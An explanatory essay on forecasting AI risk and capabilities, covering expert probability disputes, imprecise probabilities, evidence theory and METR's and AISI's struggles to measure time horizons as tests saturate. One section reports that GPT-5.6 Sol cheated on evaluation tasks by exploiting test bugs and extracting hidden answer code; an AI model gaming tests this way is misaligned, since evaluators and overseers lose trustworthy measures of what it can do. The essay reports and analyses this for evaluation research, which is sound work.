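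Forecasts over several years have gone less well. In July 2025 AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022 the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the subject experts 8.6%. Across the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit such an algorithm, but the result still suggests that the trend data are more reliable than forecasters' interpretations of them.

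Trend data also don't guarantee that a forecast is about something important. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the fine print defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought exam performance was a very poor guide to whether AI would replace workers, let alone endanger humanity. Forecasters often have to narrow a question in this way before anyone can settle it, which may make the answer less useful to governments.

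A capability forecast can still need the kind of judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, as the 60% forecast of 192-hour time horizons did. But it is much easier to defend than a forecast of extinction, because the forecaster can support most of her reasoning with measurements.

### Acting without a number

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer language. Hickman was a product manager at Metaculus and had previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, and both organisations produce the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. When they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, she asks by how much, and she also asks which range they mean when they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates.

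Numbers also let people find out where they disagree. In one of Hickman's examples, you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. You both think an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day would be worrying. You had given such an attack a 1% chance, so it would raise your estimate to one in a thousand. She had given it an 80% chance, so her estimate would rise only to 10.2%.

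The numbers in this example are not quite consistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million that "you" started with. If anything, this mistake supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have found it if she had written "negligible" and "somewhat more worried". However, consistent numbers can still be badly wrong.

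Hickman also points to a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and raised that to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Press commentators disagreed over the same weeks about whether Russia would invade. This is a good example of a useful probability for an event without an obvious reference class. But it is a single case, which Hickman chose after the fact, and there was a partial precedent in Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Forecasters also had fresh evidence every week, and nobody has comparable evidence about extinction.

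A more general reply is that a decision-maker who refuses to use a number still acts on an implicit one. Suppose a safety rule would cost £1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing £100 billion. The rule pays for itself on average if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A minister who rejects the rule because nobody can estimate that chance is acting as if it were below 1%.

This calculation shows that the minister cannot avoid taking a position, but it doesn't justify the one she takes. She may also have reasons unrelated to the probability, such as the unfairness of making one industry pay. She can still use the calculation to decide what to ask forecasters. Her decision would be the same at 3% as at 12%, but a good argument that the chance is above or below 1% would settle it.

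A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restricting AI would increase it. The commenter also thought that policies should work well whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. We can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, but Narayanan and Kapoor left their argument for the direction to a later essay, so their case against restrictions is much weaker than their case against the numbers.

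Another commenter pointed out that even a reliable single probability of AI catastrophe would include the forecaster's guess about how society will respond. Similarly, if everyone expected governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid, forecasters would put the chance of an impact close to zero, but governments would be wrong to conclude that they needn't act. A government deciding whether to adopt a policy needs two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it.

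### A 250-fold disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how widely informed people can disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. It asked them for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median estimate was initially 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the skeptics, a 250-fold gap. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, still about a 170-fold gap.

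The organisers had picked people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure the spread of expert opinion. The gap's persistence is more informative. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation for it, because the participants could summarise each other's arguments well. They also didn't expect events to settle the matter soon. One of the best test questions they found was whether an organisation such as METR would discover dangerous capabilities in AI systems by 2030, for example the ability to replicate and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

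The two groups also reasoned from different precedents. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. This is the reference class problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and the choice of precedent probably explains part of the difference between 0.10% and 25%.

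On the other hand, the numbers showed agreement that words could easily have hidden, since the labels "skeptic" and "concerned" make the groups sound further apart on some questions than they were. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, they gave 30% and 40% respectively.

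### Probabilities given as ranges

An author who cannot defend a single probability can instead give a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. This differs from an interval such as "100 to 5,000 hours", which is a range for the quantity being forecast.

A range lets an author show whether she has good grounds for 50% or no idea, a difference the IPCC also wants readers to see. If a coin has landed heads in half of several thousand tosses, she can say 50%. If the coin is untested and comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias, she can give a wide range. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. He argues that anyone who finds that unreasonable already accepts some imprecision and can only dispute how much. Critics reply that both ends of a range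 have the same problem, because an author who says "40% to 60%" has to explain why she didn't say 39% or 61%.

For an AI example, take the 60% forecast that time horizons will reach 192 hours by June 2028. Suppose the forecaster could not exactly defend her 50% chance that the trend would hold, or her 20% chance of the event if it broke. She thinks that anything from 30% to 70% is reasonable for the first and anything from 10% to 30% for the second. Her answer would then be a range:

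Lowest: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

Highest: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79

If a forecaster can only support a range of 37% to 79%, reporting that range is more honest than reporting 60%. Whether the range is useful depends on the decision. Suppose an agency can buy a precaution that would save it £50 million if the event happens and nothing otherwise. At a price of £10 million, the precaution is worth buying if the probability is above 20%. The whole range is above 20%, so the agency should buy it. At £30 million, the break-even point is 60%, which falls inside the range, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy.

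*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) starts from a natural rule that prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range. This rule leaves the agency undecided about a precaution that costs £30 million. If the agency planned for the worst case, it would expect to lose £39.5 million (79% of £50 million) without the precaution, so it would spend the £30 million. If it used the midpoint of 58%, it would expect to lose £29 million, so it would not. The forecaster's evidence cannot settle which rule is right, because that depends on how cautious the agency wants to be.

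For choices with distant consequences, probability ranges might be too wide to show which option is better. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* against always using precise probabilities, but acknowledges that using imprecise ones might leave us clueless about how our decisions affect the long-term future.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, goes further, arguing that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities. His argument uses two bets offered one after the other. Suppose the first pays our forecaster £15 if time horizons fail to reach 192 hours and costs her £10 if they do. The second pays £15 if they reach it and costs £10 if they don't. Taking both guarantees a profit of £5. The first bet is good value if the probability of reaching 192 hours is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single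 probability will accept at least one. But a range of 37% to 79% extends below 40% and above 60%, so our forecaster could refuse each bet in turn and give up a guaranteed £5.

She could avoid this by taking the second bet because she had refused the first. But her opinion about AI would not have changed between the bets, so she would need some rule besides her probabilities, as the agency did. Needing such a rule seems a tolerable drawback for an assessment body, which describes the evidence and usually leaves the decision to someone else.

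Ranges are also harder to score because a range, like the word "likely", covers many probabilities with different Brier scores. Singh and colleagues cite several proofs that ordinary scoring rules cannot reliably reward honest ranges. A forecaster with a range of beliefs has a range of expected scores for each answer, so she may not be able to tell which answer has the best expected score.

Singh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker tell the forecaster only how likely it is to use each rule for interpreting her range. If she knew that the agency would use the midpoint, she could report 58% and do just as well as with the full range. The scorer then picks a rule at random, and Singh and colleagues prove that honest reporting is her best strategy under this arrangement. An assessment body would find this difficult to apply, since it writes for many governments and cannot know how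 each of them will use its ranges.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance, while probability works best for randomness. He suggests another format that uses two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

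Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star on it and two are blank. Several answers to a question about rolling a star are then reasonable:

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How strongly does the evidence support a star? | One face out of six certainly has a star | 1/6 |
| Probability | How likely is a star? | One of the three faces you have seen has a star | 1/3 |
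| Plausibility | How far does the evidence leave a star possible? | Four faces out of six have a star or might have one | 4/6 |

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the unseen faces. Belief, probability and Plausibility would be equal if you had seen all six.

To apply this to AI, Lohn would have experts divide their assessment into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). The three numbers add up to 1, and he writes them as [C, N, I]. The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The measures follow from these numbers:

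Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

Experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons. In the next table, the first two rows show Lohn's illustration, and the last two are triplets he made up to match the 250-fold gap.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
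| Skeptic: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

The expert in the first row knows everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe would take bad luck, like rolling a star on a four-sided die with only one star. The expert in the second row has almost no evidence either way. A government might want precautions in the first case and research in the second, but it could not tell from "25%" which case it was in.

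These two rows match because Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out of the probability. This amounts to assuming that the unknown evidence would divide between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same proportion as the known evidence. In the second row, the probability is therefore determined by the 0.4% of the evidence that is known. If the expert split her ignorance evenly instead, her probability would be 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, about twice as high. When ignorance is this large, the probability mostly reflects how the expert chooses to treat what she doesn't know, which is a good reason to publish the triplet beside it.

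The skeptic and concerned triplets show that two groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe and still give probabilities 250 times apart if they disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn says only that this is mathematically possible. Given the arguments the groups actually made, he expects the concerned participants to have a higher C and the skeptics a higher N.

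Lohn concedes that experts may be no better at estimating Belief and Plausibility than at estimating probability, and possibly worse, since they have had less practice. Readers could also misunderstand the terms. Any danger that experts know almost nothing about gets a Plausibility close to 1, and people who take "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance may well take "99.7% plausible" to mean "almost certain". To avoid some of these problems, Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

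### Combining experts who disagree

Assessment bodies usually have to combine the views of several experts, and evidence theory has more than one rule for doing so. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. Suppose both put all their remaining weight on no catastrophe, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. The experts agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 consists of contradictions, where one expert predicts a catastrophe and the other rules it out.

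The standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the contradictions and scales up the rest, giving a Belief of 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule treats the contradictions as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 and Plausibility rises to 0.32. But if the experts had meant that they were ignorant about the remaining 85% and 80%, there would be no contradictions, and either rule would give a Belief of 0.32. The same two statements, "15%" and "20%", can therefore lead to a combined Belief of about 4% or 32%, depending on whether the experts meant the remainder as probability against the event or as ignorance.

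Dempster's rule can give strange results when experts sharply contradict each other. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed this with a medical case, reproduced in the *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for a statistics package. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradiction and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, so the tumour becomes certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. If one AI expert were 99% sure of a stall and another 99% sure of an explosion in capabilities, and both gave 1% to steady progress, the rule would make steady progress certain.

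The result is less absurd if we take the doctors literally. The first has ruled out concussion completely and the second has ruled out meningitis, so only the tumour remains. The trouble comes from treating fallible people as if they could rule things out. If the analyst considers each doctor 90% reliable and assigns the remaining 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 47% each for meningitis and concussion, and 1% for the tumour. But the analyst has to choose the 90% figure, and the answer depends heavily on it.

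Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts who read the same papers and follow the same trend lines seldom do. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such cases, which works roughly like an average. When he treats his two experts as only 30% reliable, their Beliefs are 0.045 and 0.06. Pooling gives 0.052, while Dempster's rule gives 0.078, which is higher than either expert's figure because the rule counts shared evidence twice. An assessment body can avoid choosing a rule by publishing the experts' triplets separately, which would also show readers whether the experts disagree about the evidence or about how much of it is missing.

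## What should be reported when the measurements behind a projection run out?

Forecasts of AI capabilities start from measurements, but in 2026 the best AI systems became too capable for some of the tests behind those measurements. METR, which introduced the time horizon, had to decide several times that year what to publish about systems it could no longer measure properly.

METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing. Investors and AI companies follow its chart of time horizons closely, so a misleading point on the chart could be expensive.

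### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) sets out the method. METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, which take a skilled human from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It measures the length of a task by the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

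An AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the success rates and the logarithms of the task lengths. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI system by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For any success rate p, the time horizon is:

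Time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's January estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon is 214 minutes, slightly below the 217 that Hobbs and colleagues give. Combining METR's 214 minutes with Hobbs and colleagues' 80% horizon of 26 minutes implies a β of about 0.66. With these values, the formula gives GPT-5 a 70% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 37% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

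METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The horizon is therefore not how long an AI system can work on its own, though people often read it that way. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A January note from METR (2026) includes a warning from one of the method's main authors that many people "overstate the precision" of the measurements.

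### Why the longest horizons are the least reliable

METR can locate the 50% point well only if it has both tasks that the AI system usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. But only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take eight hours or more, only 5 take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. In its announcement of the suite, METR (2026) reports that it has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 lengths are estimates. METR had more than doubled the number of tasks this long, from 14, but in its February progress report METR (2026) already described the new suite as "nearly saturated".

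That month, METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." It explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

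With so few long tasks, the estimate depends on results from very easy tasks, which should hardly matter. AI systems occasionally fail these tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so the best-fitting curve is shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR measured this effect by assuming that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones.

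A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had a similar effect. The software had included a penalty for steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then looked for other choices that might matter as much. The table gives its results for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
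| Successes assumed on all tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
| Adjustment for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, which AI developers cannot have seen | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

All these values lie inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last only just. METR is particularly unsure about the adjustment for task lengths. It found that a human's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the longest-looking tasks most, which would make its estimates of the best systems' horizons too high.

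Other corrections raise the horizons. METR counts only the people who succeeded, but those who gave up might have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Publishing the lowest figure in the table as the cautious one would therefore be a mistake.

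ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task took twice as long as METR thought, every system's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. METR can therefore be more confident about how fast horizons have grown than about how long they are. An error that affected only the long tasks would still distort the trend. For example, METR might have hired stronger programmers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

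A tenfold increase in the horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian suggests reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which show where human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

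### "At least 16 hours"

In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

A lower bound suits a test that has become too easy, and it can be enough for a decision. Suppose a regulator requires extra safety checks for any model with a horizon above eight hours. The bottom of the interval is above eight, so the regulator can act without knowing whether the true figure is 16 hours or 50. If the checks began at 40 hours, the regulator could not tell from the lower bound whether the model needed them.

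METR's phrase "at least 16 hours" could still mislead, because it sounds as if METR had ruled out 10 hours, but its interval goes down to 8.5. The phrase seems to mean that the best estimate is somewhere above 16 hours, where METR does not trust its own scale. "Probably more than 16 hours, and very probably more than 8" would have matched the evidence better.

Lower bounds can also distort trends that are fitted later. If several models in a row have horizons of "at least 16 hours" and an analyst enters each as 16, progress will appear to have stopped. Statisticians call such values censored and have methods for using them without treating the limit as a measurement. An analyst can apply these methods only if the publisher has clearly labelled the bounds.

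METR could instead have emphasised a higher success rate, which would have delayed the problem but answered a different question. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that Mythos had exhausted the suite only at the "arbitrary" 50% level, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He has a point, since the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour, and METR has many more tasks of about that length. But METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double its estimates of recent models' 80% horizons. At 99%, METR says it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

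METR could also say nothing. It says it publishes results once a model is public and it has an estimate "that we can stand behind". At one point its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without time horizons. METR has limited staff and warns that its chart is not a complete record, so a model may be missing only because nobody had time to test it. Readers cannot tell whether that is the reason or whether METR tried to test the model and distrusted the result. A short note could give the reason without including an estimate.

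### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR faced a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

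| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a "robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, which would take about one year on the fastest trend METR published in January and about two and a half years on the slowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

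Averaging the three would give about 117 hours, a figure that doesn't follow from any way of treating cheating. The uncertainty is about what should count as success, so averaging does not reduce it as it would reduce random error.

Each of the three numbers, by contrast, depends on an assumption that a reader can judge. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success probably overestimates the model, because finding a hidden answer does not show that it could have produced one. Discarding the attempts assumes that the tasks it cheated on were no harder for it than others of the same length. Discarding them also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

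If METR had published only the standard figure, readers might have concluded that progress had stalled, since 11.3 hours is slightly less than its estimate for Opus 4.6. If it had published only the highest figure, they might have thought that AI systems could suddenly do seven weeks of work. If it had published nothing, they would not have learned that cheating had become the main obstacle to measurement. Test designers can also learn what to fix from the three figures, because a suite that was harder to cheat on would bring them closer together.

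METR still concluded, in words, that GPT-5.6 Sol was "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art" in software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. An official who needs to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold may find this conclusion more useful than any of the three horizons. However, METR based it on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If a model did break sharply from that trend, the trend would be misleading evidence about it.

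OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Readers needed to know this, particularly because the conclusion relied on judgement and on data they could not check.

### From a doubtful measurement to a two-year projection

Projecting time horizons requires a starting point and a doubling time. METR's January announcement gives different doubling times for models since 2019, 2023 and 2024. The table uses each one to project a 12-hour horizon two years forward.

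| Trend since | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 | About 160 hours, or 4 working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | About 570 hours, or 14 working weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | About 3,500 hours, or nearly 2 working years |

The highest projection is about 22 times the lowest, and they differ only in the year the analyst starts the trend. METR calculated these doubling times before the March correction. Cutting the starting value by 20% would lower each projection by the same percentage, which is small compared with the 22-fold gap, although the correction would probably also lengthen the more recent doubling times a little.

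The projection also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. At that rate, the projection would be about 1,250 hours, roughly a third of what the new suite implies. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had also retested only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends do not cover exactly the same systems.

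The starting point matters less the further ahead a projection runs. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the lower end. Projections with doubling times of 89 and 196 days take a little over a year and a half to differ by that much. An assessor would learn more from a better measurement of today's systems for projections shorter than that, while the doubling time matters more for longer ones, even if the trend holds.

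Each starting year is a reasonable choice. The trend since 2019 uses the most data but includes systems such as GPT-2, which have little in common with current ones. The trend since 2024 reflects current methods but rests on few models, many of them near the top of the suite. An assessment body that publishes only one projection chooses the starting year for its readers. It can instead publish all three projections with their starting years and, if it needs a forecast, say how much weight it gives to each.

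*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a choice. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 arrived only weeks later, and by March Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought her forecast was much too low.

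Her forecast was precise enough to score, but METR's scale stopped working in the range she had forecast. METR's estimate for Mythos, "at least 16 hours" with an interval of 8.5 to 55, does not settle whether it was above or below her median of 24. Anyone forecasting results on a nearly saturated test should say in advance how the forecast will be scored if the test can no longer measure the result.

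### "Too early to tell"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had the same difficulty with cybersecurity. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate implies an eightfold increase and the second a 34-fold increase. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

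In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* called it "too early to tell" whether these models marked a new, faster trend. AISI could have refitted the curve with the new models and published a shorter doubling time, but it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six on every attempt. AISI uses an 80% success rate, so its experience suggests that the higher threshold Marcus favours only delays the problem.

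AISI had already made its test harder by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but results obtained under it understate what they can do, so AISI states the limit as part of the result. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. That wording is much harder to misread than "a 16-minute time horizon".

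AISI still reported a doubling time of 4.7 months, which its evidence supported. Leaving out any one model moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also reported results that did not depend on the strained scale. A newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and in 3 of 10 attempts at another simulation that no model had completed before. From these results, AISI concluded that cyber horizons were doubling in months rather than years and urged organisations to strengthen their defences immediately.

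An organisation deciding whether to improve its security probably doesn't need to know more than that. An official deciding how soon to replace the tests does, and "too early to tell" includes no probability for either answer. AISI could have said that it thought a faster trend was somewhat more likely than not. Forecasters often make such judgments from evidence this thin. Nobody can score "too early to tell" for accuracy, but it does make clear that AISI did not know.

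### Longer tasks and different measures

The most direct remedy is to build harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public models in November, including diagnostics for its time horizons. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. METR could report this result, and readers can understand it, without a time horizon.

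Some critics would still object to the measurements if longer tasks were added. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample. Errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time if they affect all tasks alike. The lack of realism is a more serious objection, because AI systems may improve faster at tidy tasks with automatic scoring than at ordinary work. Adding more tidy tasks would make the measurements more precise but would not address this objection.

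Another option is to report success rates within bands of task length, which avoids extrapolating past the longest tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* does this for the company's own research work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its AI agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A band with too few tasks can be left empty, whereas a fitted curve produces an estimate for any task length. The rate for a band can still average over large differences between kinds of work. Across OpenAI's tasks, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing certain kinds of code.

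These figures are OpenAI's own estimates, which outsiders cannot check, but they suggest much shorter horizons than METR's chart. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of the chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. That is a good reason to print the type of task beside every time horizon. METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, and success rates roughly doubled in seven months, which suggests that progress has not stalled.

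METR has also published a number that rests largely on judgement. After 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. The range shows how uncertain METR was, but readers cannot check whether it should have been wider.

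## How far does the choice of curve decide the forecast?

METR's three doubling times give very different projections, but each projection assumes that the doubling time stays constant. The doubling time might shorten, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, or lengthen if computing power becomes harder to buy. This is structural uncertainty, and a short calculation shows how much it can change the forecast.

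### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is then:

D + Dr + Dr² + ... + Drⁿ⁻¹ = D(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If D is seven months and r is 0.9, the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 6.3 and the third 5.7. Five doublings take 29 months, compared with 35 at a constant pace. Twenty doublings take 61 months instead of 140, and the next twenty take less than eight months.

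When r is below 1, the total never exceeds D/(1 − r), which is 70 months in this example. If each bounce of an idealised ball takes 90% as long as the last, the ball bounces infinitely often but still comes to rest after a finite time. Similarly, a time horizon on this curve doubles infinitely often within 70 months, so it becomes infinite on a date that can be calculated in advance.

If r is 1, n doublings take nD months and growth is exponential. Growth is superexponential if r is below 1 and subexponential if r is above 1. Of these three, only superexponential growth makes the horizon infinite in a finite time.

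### The OECD's four dates

Hobbs and colleagues used such curves in an annex to their OECD paper. In their fastest scenario, AI systems match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks by 2030, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and report that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if the reduction were 30%, in 2034 if it were 3%, and in 2037 if doubling times stayed constant.

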